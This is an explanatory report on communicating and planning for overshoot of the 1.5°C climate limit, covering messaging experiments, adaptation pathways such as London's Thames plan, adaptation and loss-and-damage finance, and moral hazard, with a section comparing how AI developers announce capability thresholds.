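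Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, feared that UNEP's candour would discourage people. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (Climate Analytics, 2026), he accepted that the world would exceed 1.5°C but complained that UNEP described the problem well and explained the solution badly, with only one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels. On this view, people lose heart when officials admit failure and offer them nothing to do about it, and officials can fix that without hiding the failure.

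### What experiments have found

Some experimental evidence supports using deadlines. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* reports a test on more than 1,000 online panel members. Some read a news article with the 12-year deadline, others read an article that rejected the idea of a deadline, and a control group read neither. The deadline article increased people's perception of climate change as a threat, their support for making it a government priority, and their confidence that they and others could do something about it. The article rejecting the deadline also raised confidence, but not support for making climate change a priority. This is evidence against the claim that deadlines produce fatalism, at least while the date is about a decade away. The experiment did not test what people think once a deadline has passed.

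Worse climate forecasts seem to do little to raise public support for climate spending and taxes. *The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) reports two experiments in Spain. In the first, 3,019 people each saw one of six scenarios for 2100, ranging from 1.5°C of warming with 15% more extreme weather to 4°C with 200% more. They rated, from 0 to 10, their support for state spending on measures such as renewable power plants and for higher taxes to pay for them. The differences between the six groups were not statistically significant, and people on the left and right did not react differently. The second experiment, with 3,997 people, held warming at 2.5°C and varied the kind of disaster, from floods to droughts. It found no consistent effect.

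These results could hide a small effect. Only about 330 people saw each future for each policy in the first experiment. Assuming their answers had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is plausible on such a scale, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 points or more. Spain is also a country where few people need persuading, since just 2% of respondents denied that the climate is changing, and 2100 is a long way off.

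Other research also suggests that effects will be small. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 results on hope and engagement with climate change. Attempts to make people more hopeful raised their engagement by 0.08 standard deviations on average. That would be about a quarter of a point on the Spanish scale, and an experiment would need roughly 2,450 people per group to detect it reliably.

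Engagement also varied with the kind of hope people had. Those who were hopeful about taking action themselves were more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while those whose hope rested on climate change not being a problem were less engaged (−0.40). These are correlations, so engagement may produce the hope. But they suggest that it is better to tell people they can still do something useful than to tell them it will probably be fine.

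In an experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries, which its researchers discuss in Scientific American, "doom and gloom" messages made people more likely to share climate information but did not change their beliefs or their support for policies, which is usually the aim of such messages. Lukas Fesenfeld, who surveyed people in Germany and the United States, also concluded that information about urgency "on its own" would probably not change policy support. He added, in Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, that governments risk less of a backlash when they are open about their climate policies.

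Very little of this research tests how people respond to news of a missed target. Pahle came closest, with a randomised European experiment about the gap between countries' pledges and the Paris goal. Participants supported collective action but had no faith in international cooperation. Responses differed between countries, and in January 2024 he had not yet found a clear pattern. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* followed a small citizens' panel and found that many members grew more pessimistic about reaching net zero as they learned what it involved, probably because they thought only the state could do it and did not trust the state to try. The panel was too small to test this link statistically.

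A larger trial may help, though it would still test how people respond to forecasts rather than to failure. *Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) registers a plan to survey 10,000 Americans, with an end date of January 2027. Some participants would receive only projections of climate damage, and others would also learn that scientists expect the economy and population to grow. The researchers predict that this added information will reduce support for drastic policies.

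None of these experiments compares the four messages about 1.5°C or measures how trust in scientists changes when a target they defended is missed. Any claim about which message will keep the public motivated is therefore mostly a guess. The available evidence does suggest that wording has only a small effect on support for policies. If so, officials gain little by making the situation sound better or worse than it is, and they might as well choose the most accurate message.

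The most accurate message about 1.5°C is that the world will exceed the limit and should still try to return to it, but will probably not succeed this century unless governments act much faster.

### How AI developers announce a possible crossing

AI developers face similar choices. A developer can insist that its safeguards will be ready in time, declare that nobody can control the technology any longer, or admit that a threshold will be crossed and work to limit the harm. It can also argue that capabilities rise by degrees, so no particular threshold matters much. That argument weakens any if-then commitment the developer has made, because reaching the threshold is what obliges it to act. The argument is still tempting because capabilities often do rise by degrees.

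*Notes from the other existential risk*, published in the newsletter climatexai, says that the climate movement "built a cliff that wasn't there" and that AI specialists are doing the same when they debate when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Its author, who has spent most of a career persuading people to care about climate change, suggests looking for preparations that would be useful whichever forecast proves right. The author accepts that the comparison has limits. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people cause emissions, and scientists agree far more about the climate than about AI.

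OpenAI's announcement of 7 August 2026 shows how hard it is to word such a warning. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It published its definition of Critical, which a model can meet either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI also listed its new security measures and said it was speaking up to be transparent with the public and security specialists.

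"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for deciding when to take precautions, because it lets a company act before it has proof. But it gives the public almost no information as a forecast, since a company could truthfully use the phrase whether it thought the chance was 5% or 95%. The announcement also gave no date for the next finding and no advice to people whose systems might be at risk, such as a hospital's head of security.

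When Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, revised its safety policy in February, it said it had expected to know when a model reached a threshold but instead found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

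Neither company gave a probability. Anthropic explained why it was unsure, which OpenAI's announcement hardly does, but its account came in a review of two and a half years of policy and did not warn anyone about a particular model. Someone with computers to protect would learn more from OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic's account would be more informative for a legislator deciding how far to trust capability tests.

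Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now thinks that its uncertainty makes for "a weak external case". The case may be stronger than that. Nuclear regulators set limits on the probability of a death, so they do not wait for proof that an accident will happen. If Anthropic's specialists thought there was even a 10% chance that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, that would be a strong case for action. The number would be a judgement, and other experts would dispute it. But it would give governments a specific claim to argue about, which is harder to ignore than a statement that the evidence is ambiguous.

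The revised policy is better in one respect, because Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including any gaps between its current protections and those it recommends for the whole industry. With a regular schedule, outsiders know when to look for changes and can more easily notice if Anthropic says nothing.

### What early disclosure gives defenders, attackers and rivals

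Early warning gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI disclosed the possible crossing 25 days before confirming it on 1 September, which would have given an organisation that installs security fixes once a month time for only about one round. Organisations can still do useful work without knowing which flaws a model will find, such as installing fixes faster, testing their backups and disconnecting machines that do not need to be online. A software maker needs the details of a newly found flaw to repair it, and the AI developer should send those privately. OpenAI also argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. If so, early access to the model may help defenders more than an early warning.

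Attackers learn from an announcement that the capability may exist and which company they could steal it from. OpenAI revealed little else, since it described no methods and named no vulnerable systems. The timing matters more, because OpenAI made the announcement while it was still adding stricter controls, and a thief could have read about Astra before they were complete. The company's pause on less secure work reduced this risk. It would be safer to secure the model first and publish a day or two later, provided that securing it does not delay the announcement by months.

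Rivals who learn that a company may have built such a model have evidence that it is possible, which may encourage them to spend more on catching up, but they also have a reason to test their own models for the same ability. A company that discloses a danger may look more reckless than a competitor that stays silent about an equally dangerous model, and this gives companies a reason not to disclose. Requiring every developer to disclose on the same terms would remove much of that disadvantage.

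Early disclosure seems worthwhile when it tells defenders what to do and withholds technical detail. Attackers who follow the field can already guess roughly what the next models will be able to do, while many hospitals and small businesses cannot.

### A specimen announcement

The following announcement is from an imaginary AI developer, writing in November about a crossing that it expects. All the figures are invented.

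> A model crosses our cyber threshold if it breaks into three of ten well-protected test systems without human help, using previously unknown flaws. Our next model has a 70% chance of crossing it between January and March. Our safeguards will not be ready before June. We will not release the model until they are ready, which can prevent most misuse but cannot stop someone from stealing the model or rivals from copying it. Software makers and hospitals should speed up security fixes now, and everyone should switch on automatic updates. We will publish new results on 15 January.

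- The threshold is a test result, so an outside examiner can check whether the model has crossed it. Three systems out of ten is an arbitrary line, and the announcement does not suggest that a model which breaks into two is safe.
- The likelihood and the date range belong together. "70%" alone could refer to any date, and "between January and March" alone would sound certain. If the company makes many such forecasts, outsiders can check whether about seven in ten of its 70% forecasts come true.
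- The sentence about June admits that there may be an unprotected period, lasting at least two months if the crossing comes by the end of March. The next sentence separates what the company can still prevent from what it cannot.
- The advice is useful even if the model never crosses the threshold, so nobody who follows it will have wasted much effort. It asks more of software makers and hospitals because they can do more, or have more to lose.
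- The next review falls early in the forecast period, and the company has to publish on that date whatever it finds. It might by then have raised the 70% to 90% or cut it to 40%, and it should explain which results changed its mind.

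## How have governments planned for the harm beyond a climate limit?

A warning that the world will exceed a limit is useful only if someone prepares for the consequences. Governments began this preparation, known as adaptation, late in the history of climate policy, partly because many of the people who cared most about the climate opposed it.

### The taboo on adaptation

In the 1980s, policymakers regarded adaptation as an obvious option. The 1992 UN climate convention recognised it alongside prevention, but prevention soon became the preferred approach. Green European Journal's *What adaptation reveals about global climate governance* recounts that people often stigmatised adaptation as defeatist, because preparing for warming implied that efforts to stop it might fail. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to become US vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" and thought it arrogant to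 assume that people could react in time.

Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, argued that this attitude could not last, for three reasons. Emissions cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate. More people were living in dangerous places, such as crowded coasts, for reasons unrelated to emissions. Developing countries, which would suffer most, were asking for help to adapt, as they had in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

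Pielke and his co-authors also objected to the convention's definition of adaptation as a response to climate change caused by emissions. That definition makes adaptation a cost of failed prevention and leaves out much of the danger people face. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while ignoring the groundwater pumping that was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. One study projected that the number of people at risk from malaria would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7%.

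Warming has increased since 2007, and presumably so has its share of the harm, but the argument about definitions still affects where money goes. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026) reports that UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15. Another 75 treated resilience to climate change as a secondary benefit. This looks like poor targeting under the narrow definition, but under the broad one some of the 75 may have been excellent investments, because a sound house or a reliable water supply protects people whatever caused the storm or drought. However, the broad definition also lets donors relabel ordinary aid as adaptation.

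In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes Gore telling The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Their need is a good reason to help them even if adaptation does take effort away from prevention.

### Preparing for more warming than the target allows

Joeri Rogelj, who wrote that the 1.5°C goal "will never die", sits on the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change. In February 2026 the board urged the EU to prepare for global warming of 2.8–3.3°C by 2100, according to *Climate, EU Advisory Committee* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026). The two positions are consistent because a target guides decisions about emissions, while drains, hospitals and sea walls have to cope with whatever warming occurs.

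Britain's official advisers took the same approach a few months earlier. In a letter to ministers on 15 October 2025, the Climate Change Committee (2025) said the country should plan for at least 2°C of global warming by 2050. It added that planners should also consider 4°C by the end of the century, which "cannot yet be ruled out". Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels* (2025) reports that the committee still thought the world could achieve the Paris goal. The committee wanted the next National Adaptation Programme, the government's plan for coping with climate change, to set a 2050 deadline for being prepared, with measurable targets every five years and a department responsible for each objective.

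France has put its planning levels into law. A decree and a ministerial order of 23 January 2026 established a "reference warming trajectory" (Jones Day, *French "Warming Trajectory" for Climate Change Adaptation Purposes*, 2026). In its draft of the order, the French Ministry of Ecological Transition started from global warming of 1.5°C in 2030, 2°C in 2050 and 3°C in 2100, and converted these to 2°C, 2.7°C and 4°C for mainland France, because land warms faster than the world as a whole. A French figure of 4°C therefore corresponds to global warming of 3°C, and is much less extreme than the 4°C in the British letter.

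| Adviser or government | Global warming to prepare for | Decisions it governs |
|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | At least 2°C by 2050; consider 4°C by 2100 | The next National Adaptation Programme, if ministers accept the advice |
| France | 2°C by 2050; 3°C by 2100 | Planning and sector documents, which will refer to it gradually |
| European advisory board | 2.8–3.3°C by 2100 | None directly; it is advice on the EU's adaptation policy |

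UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, so the French and European levels of around 3°C are roughly what governments are now on course to cause. Only the British level, 4°C, is meant to cover an unlikely, hotter outcome. The figure a planner needs depends on how long a structure will last and what happens if it fails. A road surface that will be replaced in 15 years need not withstand the climate of 2100. A reservoir dam might have to, and since its failure could kill thousands of people, engineers should also check it against 4°C.

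A reference path can inform ordinary decisions, such as whether to build a ski lift. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition (2026) expects snow cover in France's mid-altitude mountains to be 25% lower in 2030 than in the 1990s, 35% lower in 2050 and 60% lower in 2100. A council considering a lift with a 30-year loan can compare those figures with the income it would need.

But nobody can force the council to do so. According to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's summary of the public consultation on the decree, 21 contributors regretted that the path would not be legally enforceable, while three welcomed this as a first step. After the decree appeared, the deputy Denis Fégné submitted a parliamentary question, *Portée juridique et utilité opérationnelle de la TRACC*, about its legal force and practical use. The previous month, members of the National Assembly had adopted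 *Amendement N° CD49* (Barusseau, 2025), which called for a further decree on how planning documents should take the path into account.

Governments have so far planned more protection than they have put in place. France claimed in February 2026 that 80% of the actions in its adaptation plan were under way (French Ministry of Ecological Transition, *Plan national d'adaptation au changement climatique*, 2026). That is the government's own count, and it measures actions started, not whether anyone is safer. In Britain, the Climate Change Committee complained that governments had repeatedly fallen short of their own ambitions. It said the country was "not yet adapted" even to the extreme weather it already had (BBC News, *Government told to prepare for 2C warming by 2050*). The committee then published a report in 2026 with 20 objectives and more than 100 actions, which Carbon Brief says will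 inform an official risk assessment due in 2027. The European board described adaptation in the EU as "fragmented and largely reactive".

### How London decides when to decide

If a city that must protect itself for a century builds for 4°C of warming now, it may waste billions of pounds, but if it waits to see how much the climate warms, it may not have time to build anything. Adaptive pathways are a way around this problem. Planners set out several sequences of measures, postpone the expensive choices and work out in advance when they must make them.

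The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London from tidal flooding. The city relies on river walls and on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against storm tides. Engineers designed the Barrier to last 60 years, using early-1970s assumptions about the climate. Planners then had to decide in four steps what should come after it.

1. *List the options.* The planners dropped those that would not control flooding, cost too much, damaged the environment or obstructed shipping. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the four that survived: improve the existing Barrier, improve it and add areas to store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build a barrier with locks.
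2. *Find the level at which each option fails.* As the sea rises, a barrier has to close more often, which holds up ships and makes the gates less reliable. The planners' diagrams in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* therefore track closures per year as well as water levels. A barrier with locks can close as often as necessary, because boats can still pass and a second set of gates serves as a backup. But it too has a limit. Hall, Harvey and Manning, in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, identify a level at which London would also need pumps to drain the water behind the barrier.
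3. *Subtract the time needed to build the next option.* GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) puts this lead time at 20 to 30 years for a major change to the Thames defences.
4. *Set the decision trigger there.* Officials must choose while there is still time to build, even though the existing defences are still working.

The Environment Agency, which is responsible for the plan, now expects to need the new defences by 2070. With a lead time of 30 years, it must decide by 2040. Its previous deadline of 2050 would have left 20 years. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier date leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction begins. Lead times need to include these steps, which often take longer than construction.

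A date is only correct if the sea rises as fast as expected, so planners also need a trigger in centimetres:

decision level = failure level − (yearly rise × lead time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrier will fail when the sea has risen 100 cm above a reference level. The sea has already risen 40 cm, and replacing the barrier takes 30 years.

| Sea-level rise per year | Barrier fails in | Decision due in | Sea level at that point |
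|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 60 years | 30 years | 70 cm |
| 15 mm | 40 years | 10 years | 55 cm |
| 20 mm | 30 years | 0 years | 40 cm |

If the sea rises by 15 mm a year instead of 10, the time left before the decision falls by two-thirds. If planners set the trigger at 70 cm and then found the sea rising at 15 mm a year, they would have 20 years to do 30 years of work, and London would be unprotected for ten years. They should therefore base the trigger on the fastest rise they consider plausible, and keep measuring the rate as well as the level.

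Officials also have to measure often enough. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) was the plan's ten-year review. If the sea in the invented case began rising at 15 mm a year just after such a review, the decision would already be due by the time of the next one.

Waiting has been useful so far. When the Agency reviewed the plan, it found that the costs and benefits of the options were now much closer together, so it has kept them all open and will reassess them by 2030. If London had chosen a new barrier in 2012, it would have relied on figures that the Agency has since revised. But some work could not wait, and the UK government has brought the deadline for raising defences in London forward by 15 years, to 2050.

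These revisions are the best evidence that the method works, because officials measured, recalculated and moved their deadlines earlier. Beyond maintaining the existing defences, they have achieved little else. In *What needs to be done across the estuary*, the Environment Agency expects a plan for raising the defences by 2030, and the work itself depends on the many owners of the river walls. The hardest decision is still more than a decade away, and a future government could ignore even a well-chosen trigger.

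### Harm that adaptation cannot prevent

London can afford to choose between barriers, but an atoll with no high ground cannot protect itself in the same way, and planning cannot bring back a dead reef. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) summarises UNEP's latest Adaptation Gap Report, which warns that people, communities and ecosystems can reach the limits of their ability to cope. Climate negotiators call the resulting harm "loss and damage". It includes losses with no market price, such as a burial ground lost to the sea.

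Some of these limits are physical and others are financial. A town may flood because no wall could protect it, or because it could not pay for one that would. UNEP's figures suggest that money matters a great deal. Floods and landslides affected a recorded 765 million people from 2020 to 2025, 99% of them in low- and middle-income countries. These countries also contain most of the world's population, and their disaster records are incomplete, so the 99% figure does not measure how much poverty adds to the danger, though it does show where money is needed.

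### Money to adapt

Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt, or $420 billion after allowing for inflation, according to UNEP. In 2024 they received $28–32 billion in international public finance from developed countries, only $1 billion more than the year before. Loans made up 55% of the 2024 total, and about half the lending was on commercial terms. Loans are an awkward way to pay for adaptation because a project such as a sea wall may protect a town without producing income to repay them.

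At COP30 in 2025, countries called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035 but did not agree on a baseline. Tripling the $28.2 billion in public finance that UNEP counted from developed countries in 2024 would give about $85 billion a year. Tripling the $40 billion that rich countries had promised to reach by 2025 would give $120 billion, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia to Pick Up the Pieces*.

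Inflation reduces the real value of both figures. UNEP's two estimates of need imply that prices will rise by about 38%, so $85 billion in 2035 would buy what roughly $62 billion buys now. Tripling adaptation finance, as promised, might therefore only slightly more than double what it can buy. Even the higher figure would cover only 29% of the estimated need.

COP31 left the promise to triple adaptation finance in place, but still without a baseline. An early draft of the Antalya text set a figure of at least $120 billion a year, but negotiators dropped the figure before the text itself failed, according to Hindustan Times' *The price of no climate deal*. Down To Earth (2026) reports that governments also pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. Delegates did adopt a timetable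 for countries to test a set of indicators that measure progress on adaptation, Daily Sabah reports.

### The loss-and-damage fund

Governments created the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage in 2022, after more than 30 years of campaigning by developing countries and activists. When it first invited funding requests, 119 countries submitted 176, worth about $2.8 billion. The fund had set aside $250 million for this start-up phase, and in July 2026 its board raised the amount to $342 million (FRLD, 2026). That would cover about 12% of the amount requested.

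The $2.8 billion is clearly too low as a measure of the damage. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) reports that individual requests ranged from $5 million to $20 million, and one bad flood can cost a country far more. More than 200 organisations have asked for at least $400 billion a year by 2035, though they have an interest in a large number.

When COP31 ended in November 2026, the global loss and damage fund had not approved a single request. A lack of money cannot fully explain this. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reports that by April donors had paid in $448 million of the $822 million they had pledged, and that the amount paid in was more than the fund had allocated. The fund's staff had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth a total of $77.4 million. But in July the board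 decided to treat all applicants fairly and consider a broader "starter package" at its next meeting, which it postponed from October to 15–18 December.

Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role*, describes another obstacle. The World Bank holds the fund's money as interim trustee. Before the Bank signs a funding agreement, the board must establish, through a process the Bank accepts, that the recipient's standards are equivalent to those of the big development banks. South Africa's board member suggested that the co-chairs sign the agreements instead for a small scheme to help countries prepare for loss and damage. The EU and France objected, and the scheme stalled. Checks on recipients are reasonable for a fund handling public money, but the board called for requests before settling how to pay anyone.

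The shortage of money also makes the procedure harder. The member for Antigua and Barbuda called the fund "woefully undercapitalized" and said that the board was trading off people's lives. If the fund had enough money for every sound request, the board could have approved the first four without worrying about how much would be left for the other 172.

### Who is responsible for the overshoot?

Developed countries contribute to the fund voluntarily. In July their board members resisted a text "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging", although governments had already used the stronger word in an earlier decision. The board members also rejected a pledging event in 2026.

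In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, which IIASA's *Climate enters overshoot era and science and policy need to react* summarises, Ganti and five co-authors proposed a firmer basis for deciding who owes what. They want the IPCC's next assessment to keep 1.5°C as its reference point, so that scientists do not help governments drift towards a weaker target. They also want researchers to establish which feasible actions would have prevented the overshoot and who failed to take them.

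The commentary treats carbon removal, adaptation support and loss-and-damage finance as related remedies that researchers should assess together. This makes sense because they help different people. Removing a country's excess carbon in 2070 may help lower the temperature for later generations, but it would not help a family that loses its home in 2040.

Some of the same researchers had already developed a way to measure responsibility for overshoot. *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility* (Pelz, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far a region will have exceeded its fair share of emissions by the time it reaches net zero. Carbon Brief's *How to apportion 'net-zero carbon debt' if global warming overshoots 1.5C* acknowledges that a fair share can be defined in various ways, and an invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters.

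Suppose the world could emit 1,000 units of carbon from some early date, and a region with 10% of the population is entitled to 100. The region emits 140 before reaching net zero, so its debt is 40. If counting starts later, when the world has used 400 units and the region has emitted 70 of its 140, the region's share of the remaining 600 is 60. It emits another 70, so its debt is only 10, even though its total emissions are the same. Countries that industrialised early will therefore prefer a later start date than countries that industrialised recently.

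These calculations cannot settle that dispute, but they show negotiators what each definition would cost. They are still proposals for research and negotiation, and no institution can make a country pay its carbon debt.

### The Climate Overshoot Commission

The most complete attempt to plan for overshoot came from outside government. The Climate Overshoot Commission was a group of former political leaders and other public figures, chaired by Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization. Its September 2023 report, *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot*, recommended a four-part package: cutting emissions, adapting, removing carbon dioxide from the air, and exploring solar geoengineering.

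The Commission called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering and on large outdoor experiments that risked significant harm across borders, along with more research and international talks on governing the technology. Reflecting sunlight might lower temperatures within a few years, which cutting emissions cannot do. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, might disturb rainfall, and would expose the world to rapid warming if it stopped suddenly. Supporters of research argue that a government facing a disaster might try it anyway, and that everyone would then be better off knowing what it does. Opponents fear that research will make deployment more likely. In 2022, a group of academics called for an international non-use agreement that would also ban outdoor experiments and end public funding for developing the technology.

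Governments have not come close to carrying out the package. Emissions cuts and carbon removal remain far short of UNEP's best remaining pathway, and adaptation finance covers about a tenth of the need. Governments have also made little progress on governing solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert group to study the subject but withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree.

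## Does planning for a missed limit weaken the effort to prevent it?

An insured homeowner may take less care to prevent a fire because the insurer will bear most of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Planning for a missed limit could have a similar effect if people who expect protection from the consequences do less to stay within the limit. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, describe a version of this problem for solar geoengineering, in which research is the insurance policy, the government is the insurer and the public is the insured.

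Planning for a missed limit can reduce total harm even if it somewhat weakens prevention. Total harm is roughly the size of the exceedance multiplied by the harm from each unit of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adaptation cuts the harm per unit by 20% but makes people complacent, so the exceedance is 10% larger. Total harm is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times what it would have been without planning. The exceedance would have to grow by 25% to cancel the benefit, or by less if the extra warming risked crossing a tipping point. But if the government announces the plan and never builds anything, people may become just as complacent with no reduction in the harm per unit, and total harm would then rise to 1.1 times what it would have been.

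Planning could weaken prevention in at least three ways. The public may feel safer and stop supporting prevention. Governments may count on a future remedy and relax current cuts. Companies that profit from delay may cite the remedy as a reason to go slowly. Most of the experiments have been on the public, probably because it is the easiest of the three groups to test.

### What people do when they learn of a remedy

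Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* ("mitigation" here means prevention), gave people different versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which said that it improved efficiency, cut emissions or protected farms from drought. The researchers found no sign that discussing adaptation reduced concern about climate change or support for prevention. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than other moderates did, and were keener to subsidise the technology. But that increase did not appear in a second experiment, so the study is better evidence that talk of adaptation is harmless than that it helps.

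A survey about carbon removal had less reassuring results. Kim Wolske of the University of Chicago and her colleagues surveyed 984 American adults after showing them information about different kinds of removal. People saw climate change as less of a threat after reading about removal in general, about machines that filter carbon from the air, or about burning plants for energy and burying the carbon. Those who felt less threatened were also less supportive of policies to cut emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not make people feel less threatened, and it raised conservatives' support for those policies.

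The researchers inferred this indirect effect from two links. They randomly assigned what people read, so the link from the text to the sense of threat is solid. The link from threat to policy support is only a correlation, and in some cases the text also raised support directly, which offset part of the loss. University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* reports mixed results from two later experiments by the same team, which varied whether people also read about heatwaves, floods and rising seas.

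In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk and her colleagues (2016) used real money to test whether people do less to cut emissions after learning about solar geoengineering, which might seem the most reassuring remedy because it could cool the planet quickly. They gave each of 658 Germans €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 per 50 kg of carbon dioxide. People who had read about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere bought 4.6 offsets on average, compared with 4.0 for people who had read only about climate change and 4.2 for a group given a longer climate text. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

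After adjusting for education, moral views and other factors, the researchers estimated that the geoengineering text raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, a statistically significant increase. The evidence that purchases rose is weaker than the evidence that they did not fall. The researchers measured some of the moral views after people had read the text, which could have changed those views. They also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for finishing too quickly.

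Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a more careful experiment on 2,284 Americans. They hid its purpose by including texts on abortion and gene editing. Participants could donate up to 30 pence they had earned in the study. A climate charity received a donation from 15.4% of those who read about geoengineering, 14.3% of those who read about ordinary prevention, and 14.8% of those who read nothing about the climate. Clicks on a climate petition and support for a carbon tax also barely changed. The researchers conclude that any effect on donating is smaller than five percentage points in either direction. That margin is fairly wide when only 15% donate, because a fall to 10% would mean losing a third of the donors.

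One of their results suggests a different problem. People's intention to reduce their own emissions averaged 3.25 out of 5 after reading about geoengineering and 3.45 after reading about ordinary prevention. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but it is the most striking of several possible comparisons and may still be luck. People who read nothing about the climate averaged 3.29, so the gap seems to come from the prevention text raising intentions. If the gap is real, discussing geoengineering does harm by taking up time that could have gone to prevention, even if it makes nobody feel falsely safe.

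The largest test also found little effect, though its size alone does not make it conclusive. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* describes an experiment on about 340,000 Facebook users. Messages about geoengineering or carbon removal left users as willing to support a large American environmental charity as ordinary climate messages did, except when the messengers or the framing were extreme.

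### Why the experiments disagree

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo attribute much of the disagreement to the studies' methods. They compared five earlier papers and found that none combined a hidden purpose, a comparison group that also read about climate change, and a measure of behaviour. Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want. Without the right comparison group, the effect of any reminder about climate change can look like an effect of the remedy. Survey answers alone can also mislead, because people can say they support a tax without having to act on it.

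The remedies also sound different to people. Carbon removal sounds like cleaning up, while spraying particles into the sky sounds alarming. In the German experiment, 42% of those who read about spraying said they had become more worried about climate change, and only 3% said they had become less worried. The audience also matters. Wolske's team found an effect concentrated among conservatives, which the American geoengineering experiment could easily have missed because its sample was 57% liberal and 24% conservative.

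Most participants in other studies read for only a few minutes. In *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025) followed people through a six-week course on carbon removal and detected no change in their support for cutting emissions. But they could match only 29 people's answers before and after the course, and these people had chosen to take it.

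On this evidence, hearing about a remedy has little effect on the average person's support for prevention, though it may reduce support somewhat among people who were already unenthusiastic. Officials may expect a larger drop. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022) describes games in which one player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering and the other players decided how much to contribute to prevention. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering, but policymakers expected them to stop and so held it back, which left everyone worse off.

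### Governments that count on later removal

A government can weaken prevention without anyone feeling safer if it includes future carbon removal in its climate plan instead of cutting the corresponding emissions. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence.

*Implications of states' dependence on carbon dioxide removal* (Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues, 2025) examined the plans of 71 countries. Sixteen said they would rely on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon, but only nine of them said how much they would remove. Twelve expected to use machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, and five of them gave a figure. The world now removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests. Newer methods account for 1.3 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the total. Forests cannot expand indefinitely, and the removal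 countries have already pledged would need about a billion hectares of land by 2060, equal to two-thirds of the world's cropland.

In Finland's long-term strategy, carbon removal takes the place of emissions cuts, at least on paper. One of its two routes to net zero depends on removing a large amount of carbon dioxide by burning plant matter and burying the carbon. The other does without that removal and needs what the strategy calls "extremely stringent" cuts in emissions.

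If the removal were unavailable, however, Finland might miss its target rather than make the stringent cuts. This is the hardest part of the question, because a promise of removal deters only cuts that a government would otherwise have made. The promise does good only if the government removes more than it leaves uncut because of the promise. If a government promises to remove 100 tonnes and therefore leaves 30 tonnes uncut, later removing 50 tonnes would leave the atmosphere 20 tonnes better off, while removing only 10 would leave it 20 tonnes worse off.

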